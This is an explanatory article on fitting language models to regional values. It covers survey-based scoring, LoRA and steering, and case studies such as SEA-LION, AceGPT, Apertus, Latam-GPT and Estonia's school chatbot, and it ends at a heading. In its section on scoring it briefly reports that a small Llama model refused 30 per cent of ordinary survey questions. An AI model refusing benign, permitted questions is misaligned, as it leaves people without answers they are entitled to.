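# Fine-tuning language models to local values, and the limits of a personal model for every user

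## Values, fine-tuning and steering: the terms needed

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. Governments, research institutes and companies adapt such models so that their answers fit the values of one country or language community. These adapted models are called regional models, and governments often call theirs "sovereign". Some developers also want to fit models to individual users, whose views may differ from those of most compatriots. They disagree about whether each person needs a separately trained model or whether cheaper methods are enough.

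People in very different societies now ask the same few models moral and practical questions. By default, the models answer most like people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) reports that Tao and colleagues found this in five GPT models.

### Language, local knowledge, style and values

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether she should move back to her home town to look after her father, who lives alone and has had a stroke. A "local" model can get four separate things right in its reply. Language means correct and natural Korean, Polish or Swahili. Local knowledge covers facts such as the care benefits her father can claim, the leave her employer must grant and the price of a nursing home nearby. Style includes the form of address and how soon the reply turns from sympathy to practical advice.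 Values determine how much weight her duty as a daughter gets against her job, her marriage and her own health. A reply in flawless Korean, with the right honorifics and the correct benefit rules, may still assume that her career comes first.

This division adapts one from *Challenges and Strategies in Cross-Cultural NLP* (2022), which distinguishes linguistic form and style, common ground (the knowledge people share), "aboutness" (what people care to convey) and values. These categories overlap. Japanese levels of formality, an example from the same paper, reflect the hierarchy of Japanese society, so a choice of style partly expresses a value.

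In practice, a model can do well on one of the four without doing well on the others. *Multilingual != Multicultural* (2025) compared Google's Gemma models and OpenAI's models with survey answers from speakers of several languages. In Portuguese, the more capable models also came closer to people's values, but in some other languages the pattern was inconsistent. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) concludes from such results that researchers should test language coverage and cultural competence separately. In *AdaCultureSafe* (2026), models that gained knowledge of a country's customs showed no matching gains in how respectfully they answered questions about those customs. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) points out that a model may endorse steep hierarchy in a questionnaire yet write a blunt workplace email. Developers therefore can't assume that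 training on more text in the local language will give a model local values, though it may be worthwhile for other reasons.

The usual reference for human values is the World Values Survey (WVS), an international survey of social, moral and political attitudes. It began in 1981 and covers almost 120 societies, with a standard questionnaire and a representative national sample in each. Its seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022, surveyed 93,728 people in 64 countries. In one item close to the woman's question, respondents say how far they agree that "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents". *Family policy from a global perspective*, an article in the *International Journal of Population Studies*, reproduces this wording.

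The percentages below come from the World Values Survey files for China (2023), Germany (2023) and South Korea (2024). They leave out the few people who did not know or gave no answer. They are based on raw case counts, so they describe the samples and only roughly the populations.

| Answer | China | Germany | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree strongly | 62.2 | 10.6 | 9.5 |
| Agree | 36.2 | 37.6 | 48.8 |
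| Neither | 0.6 | 15.2 | 31.9 |
| Disagree | 0.9 | 28.5 | 9.4 |
| Disagree strongly | 0.0 | 8.1 | 0.4 |

Almost everyone in the Chinese sample agrees, while the Germans split and a third of the South Koreans take neither side. East Asian countries don't share a single view of filial duty, and Japan differs too. Dentsu Institute's *9 Distinctive Trends in Japan* (2021) reports that Japanese respondents trust their families and consider them important but feel little duty to provide long-term care for parents, so a developer who inferred that duty from family trust would build the wrong model.

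### Where a value can be put

A developer who wants the reply to give more weight to filial duty can work on the prompt, on the model's weights or on its activations. (There are other places, such as the rule that picks each next word, but the disputes over countries and users turn mostly on these three.)

With prompting, the developer only adds text to the model's input, and the model itself does not change. Cultural prompting tells the model to answer as a person from a named country or group. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (Dang, Kieu and Masud, 2026) uses a short version, which gives only a country of residence, and a longer one built from the WVS. The longer version is a profile that gives, for each question, the wording of the answer category nearest the country's mean answer. The equivalent for one person is a user profile, text about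 that person's preferences or history.

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns input into output. Developers commonly change them after the original training in two ways. Continued pretraining is further training on large amounts of raw text, such as newspapers and books in the local language. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions about family obligations paired with the answers the developer wants. A regional project may do both, in that order. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each version is a complete new model as large as the original.

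Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids this. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, start from the fact that a model consists largely of matrices, rectangular grids of weights. Take one such matrix W, which turns an input x of d_in numbers into an output of d_out numbers. LoRA freezes W and trains two thin matrices beside it: A, with r rows and d_in columns, and B, with d_out rows and r columns. Their product BA has the same shape as W, so the two can be added, and the output changes from Wx to

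(W + BA)x = Wx + BAx.

LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning because the rank, r, is small. W holds d_in × d_out weights, whereas A and B together hold r(d_in + d_out), as *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out. With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and a rank of 8, W has 16,777,216 weights and the pair has 65,536, or one for every 256 in W. The small rank also restricts the changes that BA can express. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model to a task needs no more than such a restricted change, and on the standard language tasks they tried, LoRA did about as well as full fine-tuning or better. Those tasks did not test whether such a change can capture the values of a population.

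Training starts with B at zero, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. Its behavior then changes only through training on the examples. The trained pairs of B and A, one pair for each adapted matrix, together form an adapter. An operator can add BA into W once, after which the model runs as fast as the original, or keep the adapter separate and swap it for another. The mathematics is the same whether an adapter is for a country or for one person. A per-user adapter is for one person, and the operator loads it when that person uses the model.

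Activations are the numbers that exist only while the model is working. At each layer, every piece of text has a long list of them, written h. Activation steering adds another list of the same length, the steering vector v, with a strength α:

h′ = h + αv.

Steering leaves the weights unchanged, and setting α to zero restores the original model. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues obtained a vector from a single pair of prompts. They recorded the model's activations at one layer for "Love" and for "Hate" and subtracted the second set from the first. When they added the difference as the model generated text, it continued "I hate you because" by calling the other person beautiful.

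Dang and colleagues apply the idea to cultural values, using many pairs instead of one. Each pair combines the same dilemma with two opposite choices, and v is the average difference between the two sets of activations. For the stroke patient's daughter, one version would end with her moving home and the other with her staying in her job and paying for care. A positive α should push the model's answers towards filial duty and a negative one away from it. (Hu and colleagues also use α, but for a constant that scales the adapter's output during training.) *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that steering usually needs less data than fine-tuning and works alongside prompts. Unlike prompts and adapters, steering also depends on the value corresponding to something close to a single straight direction among the activations.

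*Fleet Pilot* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes all three interventions for one user u. An operator can add a selection from the user's history to the query in the prompt, change the weights from θ to θ + δ_u, or add a scaled direction to the activation h. The operator can also combine them, so a finding that one works does not by itself count against the others.

### Scoring a model against a survey

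To compare a model with a population, a researcher needs the model's answers as percentages for each option, like the survey's. Czolgowski and Iyasele describe a persona in the prompt by country, sex, age group and education, add the survey question, and ask for a single number. They repeat this 100 times and count the answers. Other researchers use the probability that the model assigns to each option, or ask the model to estimate what percentage of the group would choose each one. In work by Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto that Czolgowski and Iyasele review, asking for percentages gave the results closest to the human ones, and models that could describe a group's opinions accurately often failed to reproduce them when answering as its members.

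The usual measure of the gap is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, answers have to move along the scale to turn one set of percentages into the other. On an ordered scale, one can compute it by finding each group's cumulative share at every point, meaning the share of answers at or below that point, and summing the absolute differences between the two groups. Here is an example with four options.

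| Option | People, % | Model, % | People, running total | Model, running total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 20 | 30 | 90 | 60 | 30 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The differences sum to 100 per cent, so the distance is 1.0. Moving the answers directly gives the same total, because 30 per cent of the model's answers move three steps, from option 4 to option 1, which adds 0.9, and another 10 per cent move one step, from 3 to 2, which adds 0.1. The largest possible distance on a four-point scale is 3, when all the people choose one end and the model always chooses the other. Dividing by 3 gives the normalised distance, 0.33, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Some papers report one minus this figure, so that a higher score is better.

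This measure is used because it counts the steps between answers. If everyone in a country answers "agree strongly", a model that always answers "agree" is one step away, and a model that always answers "disagree strongly" is as far away as possible. A measure that only compares the options one by one would score both models as completely wrong.

The care question gives example distances between real populations, calculated from the counts above and divided by 4 because the scale has five points. The Chinese and German samples are 0.36 apart, the Chinese and South Korean samples 0.26, and the South Korean and German samples only 0.11.

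The human answers behind any such score are also a sample. Czolgowski and Iyasele resampled the survey answers to see how much the distance would vary. The 95 per cent interval was roughly 0.30 wide for groups of about ten respondents, against less than 0.05 for groups of more than 300. Small differences between models on a narrow group, such as elderly women with little schooling, may therefore be sampling noise.

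The survey questions also call for caution, because they mostly elicit abstract attitudes. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) objects that such answers offer little evidence of how people balance values in a particular situation. A respondent may agree that children owe their parents care and still think that a particular daughter should keep her job rather than leave it to care for hers. Models also often fail to answer direct questions. When Dang and colleagues gave a small Llama model the longer country profile, it refused 30 per cent of the survey questions. They therefore rewrote WVS items as dilemmas with two options and compared the probabilities the model gave each option. In a check on 65 Vietnamese respondents, direct answers and choices in the dilemmas were significantly related for six of the ten values tested, so the dilemmas are a useful addition to the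 survey but hardly a replacement for it.

### Three targets

A low distance is a good result only if the aim was to match the population's answers, and there are other aims. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three ways a model can accommodate people who disagree.

A *steerably pluralistic* model faithfully reflects a given attribute, such as a culture, a school of thought or a particular value, when asked to. A regional model of this kind tends to give the typical local answer, so in China it would tell the daughter that she has a strong duty to her father. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this risks stereotyping, because an attribute like "German" covers people who disagree.

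A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as the reference population does. If asked the care question many times, a model for Germany would strongly agree in about 11 per cent of its replies and strongly disagree in 8 per cent. Researchers who want to simulate a survey need such a model. It suits the daughter less well, because she asks once and would get one opinion picked at random. The model would also express harmful opinions as often as the population holds them. Training can make this kind of pluralism harder to achieve by causing flattening, the loss of differences between people or groups in a model's answers.

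An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. The daughter would read the case for moving home, the case for staying and perhaps some arrangement in between. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues include those that have suggestive but inconclusive evidence behind them, or that "significant swaths of the population" would accept. The second test might well exclude the view of the one per cent of the Chinese sample who reject the duty, and the daughter would then miss the reply she needed to hear.

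A model can give a country's typical answer and still match the spread of answers there poorly, especially where opinion is divided. A model that always gave the most common German answer, "agree", would be 0.27 away from the German sample, more than twice as far as the South Korean sample is. In China, where opinion is nearly uniform, always answering "agree strongly" would leave a distance of only 0.10. Matching the typical answer and matching the spread are easily confused. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) places cultural alignment under steerable pluralism, but lists the widely used survey benchmarks as tests of distributional pluralism. It also places personalisation under steerable pluralism. With a single user there is no population to match, so the model has only that person's view to get right.

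## The case for building national and regional models

People who want national and regional models argue that no model is neutral on a question like the daughter's. Someone chose the text it learned from, wrote or bought the example answers, and decided which replies to reward. Those choices determine how much weight the model gives her duty to her father against her job. When companies in California or Hangzhou make all of them, a society that uses the model in its schools, clinics and ministries takes on values it did not choose. It can't easily inspect those values, and the company may change them in the next release. They conclude that institutions accountable to the society should control the training data, the weights and how the model behaves.

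Officials emphasize different reasons for building these models. Chile launched Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, in February 2026. According to Marca Chile's *Latin America now has its first artificial intelligence model* (2026), the project began because existing systems represented the region's cultures and languages poorly. Access Partnership's *Launch of the First Open Large Language Model for Latin America* (2026) stresses governance, arguing that the region has mostly consumed models and should now also build and shape them. In India, the minister who launched the publicly funded BharatGen called it a mission to create AI rooted in Indian values and ethos, as Outlook Business reported in *India Launches BharatGen*. The government's Press Information Bureau describes another Indian developer, Sarvam, mainly as a way to rely less on foreign AI.

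Some developers, such as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), go further than the officials. In *AceGPT, Localizing Large Language Models in Arabic*, they say it is necessary to fit models to a specific cultural environment because mainstream models fail on local values. Native speakers notice such failures. In one case from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026), two models answered the same sensitive Arabic prompt and received average ratings of 1.33 and 5.00. The lower-rated answer treated family as a purely relative construct, while the higher-rated one started from the community's shared norms.

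The complaint that foreign models don't reflect local values is separate from the complaint that foreign companies control them. Even if a foreign model matched Chilean opinion perfectly, Chileans would still depend on a company that could change it at any time. A model that Chileans controlled could also match Chilean opinion badly. Much of the disagreement about regional models comes from people defending one complaint with evidence for the other.

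### How SEA-LION is made

SEA-LION (Southeast Asian Languages in One Network) is one of the best-documented regional models. AI Singapore, a national research programme, develops it with money from Singapore's National Research Foundation. *SEA-LION* (2025) describes how version 3 was built. That version covers eleven languages, including Indonesian, Thai, Tamil, Khmer, Chinese and English.

The developers began with two existing models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion, and trained both in similar stages. The first stage was continued pretraining on 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), about 55 per cent of them in regional languages. The model learns vocabulary, grammar and facts from this text, along with any attitudes the text expresses.

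The next step was instruction tuning, fine-tuning on pairs of a request and a good answer. It turns a program that continues text into one that responds to people. *SEA-LION* used 9.5 million pairs in a first round and 7.3 million in a second. Gemma and Qwen models, from Google and Alibaba, generated 5 million of them.

For preference alignment, the developers used SimPO (simple preference optimization). Each training example has a question, a preferred answer and a rejected one. SimPO adjusts the weights until the model's average log-probability per token is higher for the preferred answer by a set margin. Afterwards the models wrote longer, more helpful and more sensitive replies, but they did worse on some tasks and followed instructions less well in some languages.

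The developers repaired this damage by model merging, which combines the weights of several models directly, without further training. It requires models of the same architecture, normally descendants of one base. In a common form, if θ₀ is the base and θ₁ and θ₂ are two descendants, the merged model is

θ = θ₀ + λ₁(θ₁ − θ₀) + λ₂(θ₂ − θ₀),

where λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much of each descendant's change to keep. *SEA-LION* merged the aligned models with earlier versions of themselves and with other openly available models. The Llama version's average on SEA-HELM, a test suite for Southeast Asian languages, was 51.30 after alignment and 61.84 after the final merge. The developers chose what to merge by trying combinations and keeping those that scored well.

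Later versions of SEA-LION used different base models. *OpenSeal* (Nguyen, Qorib and Ng, 2026) describes two branches of version 4, one made by further pretraining Gemma on about 500 billion tokens and the other by further pretraining Alibaba's Qwen on about 100 billion. Version 4.8, from September 2026, starts from Nvidia's Nemotron 3, so within a few releases SEA-LION has used base models from four companies, three American and one Chinese.

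AI Singapore's *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) also reports the compute used to train its two models. The larger has 120 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. Its continued pretraining covered 33.5 billion tokens and took 187 hours on 32 Nvidia H200 chips. The later stages started with 112 chips and lasted 24 hours. The total is roughly 8,700 chip-hours, or about $35,000 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, was trained on more text (150 billion tokens) and needed about 4,500 chip-hours. These figures exclude salaries, data collection, failed runs and everything Nvidia spent on Nemotron.

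### What an adapted model inherits

A base model comes with a tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. AI Singapore kept the tokenizer from its Nvidia base because replacing it would have meant changing the model's input and output layers too. For Khmer, Lao and Tamil, this tokenizer produces about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer. Khmer text therefore fills the model's context window about five times as fast, and the model learns less from a given amount of Khmer training. More regional data cannot fully make up for this.

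Values are harder to trace, but they could enter at several points in the recipe. One is the earlier training. Meta reported training Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, and the 110 billion regional tokens in *SEA-LION*'s continued pretraining are less than one per cent of that. The regional text can matter more than its share suggests, because it comes last in training. Still, it would be surprising if so small an addition replaced the attitudes the model had already learned.

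Instruction data is another. If Gemma or Qwen writes the model answer to a question about an ageing parent, the regional model learns that answer's balance between duty and independence as well as its wording. Version 4.8 leans less on such ready-made answers and more on *on-policy distillation*, in which a larger "teacher" model corrects a smaller "student". The student writes a reply, and the teacher computes, at each position, which tokens it would have considered likely. Training then reduces the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence,

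D(p_S ‖ p_T) = Σ p_S(y) log [p_S(y) / p_T(y)],

where p_S(y) and p_T(y) are the probabilities that student and teacher give to token y. The sum becomes large when the student favours a token that the teacher considers unlikely. For example, a token with probability 0.5 for the student and 0.05 for the teacher contributes 0.5 × ln 10, or about 1.15, whereas it would contribute nothing if the two agreed.

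The teacher for version 4.8 is Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters. If the student had learned from Malay text to tell the daughter that she ought to go home, but Nemotron Ultra gave that advice a low probability, distillation would train the student not to give it. After distillation, AI Singapore merged each student with one of Nvidia's finished models. So the stages that most shape a chatbot's manner and judgement rely heavily on one American company's models.

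The result does not necessarily have American values. The prompts are in Southeast Asian languages, and a large model may well give different advice in Malay and in English. Part of the data also comes from AI Singapore's own instruction collection. How Nemotron Ultra answers questions about filial duty in Malay is an empirical question, and SEA-HELM hardly tests it. The suite tests cultural knowledge and, in Filipino, whether replies suit everyday situations, but none of its eight categories compares the model's answers with a survey of the population. AI Singapore's published aims are also mostly about language, and the gains there are large. The 120-billion-parameter model's overall score rose from 49.30 to 63.44.

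### Training on values: AceGPT and Apertus

Only a few projects have trained a model with a signal that is explicitly about values. AceGPT, an early Arabic project from universities in China and Saudi Arabia, shows how much the choice of signal matters.

Huang and colleagues asked several models 20 questions in Arabic and counted the people named in the replies. Arabic names made up 12 per cent of the names in replies from Jais, an existing Arabic model, and 27 per cent of those from GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers suspected the training data, because names like John and Alice are common in a popular instruction set that developers often translate into other languages. They therefore collected questions that Arabic speakers had asked on Quora, where the most frequent names include Mohammed and Ali.

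Huang and colleagues also noticed that GPT-4's advice depended on the language of the question. When they asked in English whether a woman is forbidden to confess her love to a man, it answered no and mentioned changing social norms. In Arabic, it answered that Islam does not necessarily forbid this, but that she should do so decently and follow Islamic teachings. They took this as evidence that GPT-4 could supply local values when prompted in Arabic, and had it write new Arabic answers for the fine-tuning data instead of translating English ones.

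The part aimed most directly at values is a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a score. To train it, the developers took 40,000 of the Quora questions, had AceGPT write two answers to each, and asked GPT-4 which was better. GPT-4 tended to pick whichever answer came first, about 80 per cent of the time, so they asked twice with the order switched and kept only the pairs on which it chose the same answer both times. That left 12,000. They added another 12,000 pairs from public English datasets, which human annotators had labelled. The reward model r then minimises, over all pairs,

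L = −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)),

where x is the question, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, and σ the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. When both answers get the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 points and rises to 2.13 when it trails by 2. In a final stage of reinforcement learning on 30,000 further questions, AceGPT learned to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

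In AceGPT, "Arabic values" thus means GPT-4's choices of the better answer to Arabic questions, mixed with an equal number of English-language preferences. Huang and colleagues compared GPT-4's choices with human ones on 800 examples and found a correlation of 0.84, which makes the method less circular than it sounds. In an earlier check on 100 examples, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human evaluations at 0.76, but the ratings of the two native speakers who judged each example correlated at only 0.54. Where Arabic speakers disagree that much, a single score per answer can reflect only one view or a compromise. The consistency filter may also have removed many of the contested questions, since GPT-4 is more likely to switch its choice when it rates two answers about equally.

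Switzerland's Apertus, which EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss national supercomputing centre trained from scratch, is aligned to the Swiss AI Charter, eleven articles on how the model should behave (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025, *Apertus*). The developers used Qwen3-32B, an Alibaba model, to score candidate answers by how well they fit the charter. QRPO (quantile reward policy optimization) converts each score into a rank, the share of the model's own answers to the same question that would score no better, and trains the model towards high-ranking answers. The developers treated controversial topics separately. They also surveyed people about the charter and found approval for it.

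Citizens can read a charter, object to an article and ask for a change, which is an advantage over a large collection of preferences. A charter can also set out how the model should handle disagreement without settling which side is right, so it doesn't have to assume that all Swiss people think alike. But approval of a charter, like answers to abstract survey questions, reveals little about how people want a principle applied in a particular case. During Apertus's training, a Chinese model applies the articles thousands of times, once for each answer it scores. The Swiss developers could replace that model or check its scores against the judgments of Swiss readers, but users of a closed foreign model can't do either.

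Local values can also be applied through a moderation filter. *FanarGuard* (2025) describes a filter that takes account of culture, designed to accompany Fanar, Qatar's Arabic-centric AI platform. Such a filter can block offensive replies without retraining the model, but it doesn't improve the replies it lets through. *Localization of Large Language Models to Arabic Norms, Culture, and Values*, from the Dubai Future Foundation, proposes testing existing Arabic models against a detailed classification of local contexts and adapting them to the differing norms of Arabic-speaking countries.

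Newer and larger models aren't necessarily trained more on values. *Jais 3* (2026) presents a family of Arabic-centric models with 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. One late stage of their training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model is rewarded for answers that can be checked. This stage improved Arabic instruction following by 7.0 points on average and Arabic linguistics by 5.4 to 9.1 points, with the gains concentrated in the three fields it trained on. This method suits grammar, where an answer is right or wrong, but not value questions such as whether a daughter should leave her job, because no checker can verify the answer.

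### Adapting a model or starting from scratch

Latam-GPT, like SEA-LION, is an adapted model. Convergencia Latina's *How Latam-GPT was built, the LLM made by and for Latin America* (2026) gives its base as Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, although launch coverage calls it the first large language model designed entirely in and for the region. The regional contribution is the data and the further training. SpaceDaily reports more than eight terabytes of data, mainly in Spanish and Portuguese, and a budget of $550,000, most of it from the Development Bank of Latin America (CAF) and CENIA, the Chilean research centre that leads the project. AlgeriaTech, a minor outlet, puts the training text at over 300 billion tokens in *A Continent Builds Its Own AI*. The developers plan to add Indigenous languages later.

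Sources differ on how many countries are behind Latam-GPT. bne IntelliNews' *Chile launches Latam-GPT in push for regional AI sovereignty* (2026) reports more than 60 institutions and nearly 200 specialists in eight countries, while Latin America Reports' *Latam GPT* (2026) says Chile introduced the model with 15 other countries. AlgeriaTech refers to eight "core" countries, so the larger number may include governments that supported the project without doing much of the work. This matters for the sovereignty argument because supporting a launch does not in itself give a country a say over the model's weights.

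India is funding its own foundation models, which is an expensive approach. Its government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, according to Digital India, and approved $1.2 billion for it. *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI* reports that several Indian developers were encouraged by DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built a leading model for far less than its rivals had spent. The mission supports 12 organisations that are building foundation models, and Digital India advertises 38,000 chips for them at ₹65 an hour, or about 74 US cents.

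Sarvam, which trains its models from scratch, has money and computing time worth ₹246.72 crore from the mission (a crore is ten million). The BharatGen consortium, led by IIT Bombay, received the largest grant, ₹988 crore ($112 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India's Big AI Build*. At the same exchange rate, Sarvam's support is worth about $28 million.

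| Project | Starting point | Published money or compute |
|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION 4.8, larger model | Nvidia's Nemotron 3 | about 8,700 chip-hours |
| Latam-GPT | Meta's Llama 3.1 | $550,000 |
| Sarvam | from scratch | about $28 million in public support |
| BharatGen | new foundation models | $112 million in public support |
| Apertus | from scratch | 15 trillion tokens, up to 4,096 chips |

The entries are not strictly comparable, since a grant may cover several models and years of salaries. But the computation used in training can be compared roughly by multiplying the number of active parameters by the number of tokens. By that measure, the original training of the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took about 2,600 times as much computation as the continued pretraining of the larger SEA-LION 4.8.

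Building a model from scratch gives developers control over early decisions that they cannot change when adapting Llama or Nemotron. Hernández-Cano and colleagues left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, including pages collected before the owners opted out. Their training text covered 1,811 languages, and about 40 per cent of it was in languages other than English. They also released the code, the intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the data, so outsiders can check what went in.

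Indian researchers make a similar argument about language. When Bodhan AI, a project at IIT Madras, released four open-weight models for education in September 2026, the institute's Balaraman Ravindran said that India had to go beyond adapting existing models and develop its own foundational capabilities (The Week, *New multi lingual AI stack from IIT Madras aims to personalise education*, 2026). The problems Nvidia's tokenizer has with Khmer and Tamil support his argument. But training a model from scratch doesn't give its developers complete ownership. Sarvam trained on Nvidia hardware (India Science and Technology, *Sarvam AI Unveils Indigenous Multilingual Foundation Models at India AI Impact Summit*), and the Apertus team needed Qwen to read its charter.

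### Paying to keep up

The most damaging practical objection is that national and regional models are hard to keep up to date. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* points out that models need constant updating, and that Silicon Valley's advantage lies in sustained investment as much as in initial capital. According to SpaceDaily, Latam-GPT's budget gives it "no chance" of competing with the large commercial models. Many of Latin America's best researchers also leave for better-paid work in the Global North. A ministry may thus pay for a model that is respectable at launch but obsolete two years later, when people go back to the foreign chatbot and the local model's values no longer affect them.

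Supporters answer that they don't need to win that race. CENIA offers Latam-GPT free to companies and public institutions to build on, and its director, Álvaro Soto, mentions hospitals with logistical problems as possible users. A hospital doesn't need the model that is best at mathematics. Adaptation also lets a small team benefit from progress at the frontier, because each new open model gives it a better base. AI Singapore has moved from Llama and Gemma to Qwen and then Nemotron, and it can move again because each adaptation takes only a few thousand chip-hours.

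Adapting an existing open model costs less than training a new one, but it gives a country less control. Projects that do this, such as SEA-LION, depend on foreign companies continuing to publish strong models, and they inherit those companies' choices about data, tokenizers and often what counts as a good answer. Projects that make these choices themselves, such as Apertus, must pay for a new base model every time the old one falls too far behind.

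A government that adapts a downloaded model at least gets a copy that the supplier can't alter or switch off, so a policy change in California no longer changes the advice people get in Santiago. If it later switches to another base model, it keeps the regional text, the tests written by native speakers and the staff who know how to train a model. For a government mainly worried that a supplier might cut it off or quietly rewrite the answers, this may well be worth a few hundred thousand dollars. A government that wants the model to share its people's values needs a training signal that reflects those values, and so far most of the money has gone into language ability.

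## The case for adapting one global model within fixed limits

A government can also leave the base model with the company that built it and negotiate a local version. Estonia did this for its schools. Only about a million people speak Estonian, a small population to support its own model. Riin Saadjärv, the education ministry's head of education technology, explained in The Innovator's *Focus On AI* that the ministry negotiated with Mistral, a French developer, but found its product wasn't ready. Estonia works with OpenAI and Google instead.

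OpenAI argued in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (6 February 2026) that few countries can develop a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time), so most do better to adapt the best model available. The costs of the Indian and Swiss projects support this argument. A country with a localised ChatGPT can also move to OpenAI's next model without paying to train it.

A government that controls a model's weights can train it to give whatever answers the government likes. If every local version has to stay within one published set of rules, people can look up what their government was able to change. People who trust a foreign company more than they trust their own government therefore have a reason to prefer the global model.

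### What Estonia changed

Estonia's app runs on ChatGPT Edu, the version of ChatGPT for schools and universities. Thian writes in *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools* that the education ministry, Estonian university researchers and OpenAI adapted it together. The programme belongs to the AI Leap Foundation, which gets half its money from the state and half from companies.

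The app tutors pupils by asking them questions before it gives them answers. The Estonian Language Institute helps improve its Estonian and its cultural accuracy. Ivo Visak, who runs the foundation, told Thian that pupils also treat AI tools like diaries, mixing schoolwork with personal troubles. A pupil in distress needs the Estonian emergency number, 112, and the name of a local youth service, but a model with American defaults may suggest calling 911. According to Apolitical, a website for public servants, Estonia insisted that the app recognise signs of distress and that nobody use pupils' conversations to train the underlying model.

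Much of this localisation consists of written instructions to the model. In its education newsletter, *The Future Starts in This Room*, OpenAI describes the Estonian version as ChatGPT with prompts customised to Estonian teaching and culture. The foundation's own team keeps revising the system instructions, which the model receives before a conversation begins. This costs little, and the foundation can correct a mistake without retraining the model.

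OpenAI reported in May 2026 that ChatGPT Edu had reached over 20,000 Estonian students and 4,600 teachers. A 12-month randomised trial is meant to test whether the students learn more. Early opinions of the app are lukewarm. Park's *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of OpenAI's report on AI in schools, gives an average satisfaction of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 respondents and a net promoter score of −27.5, meaning far more people would discourage others from using the app than would recommend it. Visak had foreseen a similar response in ERR News' *Students may not be interested in using AI developed with state participation*, where he pointed out that pupils already carry a device that answers everything. Estonia is nevertheless extending the programme in the 2026/27 school year, according to Eurydice, the European network for information on education systems.

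Estonia mostly changed language, local knowledge and style. Socratic tutoring reflects a view of what school is for, but the pilot hardly tests whether OpenAI would let a country decide what the model says about moral questions, such as how much a daughter owes her father.

### What the rules allow

OpenAI sets its limits in the *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how its models should behave. It ranks instructions by authority. Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. Below them are OpenAI's system-level rules, then instructions from developers who build on the model, then instructions from users, and finally "guidelines", which even context can override. For example, the model normally avoids swearing, but a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly overrides that guideline.

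In its February 2026 statement, OpenAI applies some commitments to every use of its models and others only to products it offers directly to consumers.

| Commitment | Where it applies |
|---|---|
| No help with severe harms such as mass violence, persecution or mass surveillance | Everywhere |
| No use for large-scale manipulation or exclusion, or for eroding civic participation | Everywhere |
| Protection of people's privacy | Everywhere |
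| Easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information | OpenAI's consumer products |
| Localisation may affect language or tone, but not the substance or balance of facts | OpenAI's consumer products |
| Clear notice of anything left out for legal reasons, and of anything added | OpenAI's consumer products |

The notice must appear in each affected reply and state what type of information was removed and why, without disclosing the information itself. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* also exempts changes made to comply with the law from the limit on localisation. A government that wants a subject removed from the consumer version of ChatGPT therefore has to make it illegal, and users will see that something is missing.

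OpenAI encourages developers and organisations with ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the consumer commitments, but doesn't require it. It reasons that the commitments may not make sense in every case (a bank's customer-service bot has no need to discuss elections) and that anyone can use the consumer version instead. But schools and ministries get their models through developers or organisational subscriptions. ChatGPT Edu reaches pupils through an institution, so the Estonian app, which OpenAI presents as its example of localisation, probably isn't bound by the stricter consumer commitments.

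The rule on facts also leaves unclear whether a local version may express different values. OpenAI writes that AI should reflect "cultural norms and values", yet it permits changes to language and tone and forbids changes to the substance or balance of facts. Advice that a daughter should move home is not a fact, but it is more than a matter of tone. A Korean version that gave more weight to filial duty could comply if it described her choices accurately. But a strict reader could object that leaving out the case for keeping her job changes the substance of the reply. An Overton-pluralistic answer, which presents several reasonable views, fits the rule most easily, but a government that wants its country's typical view may find it too neutral.

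### The version for the Emirati government

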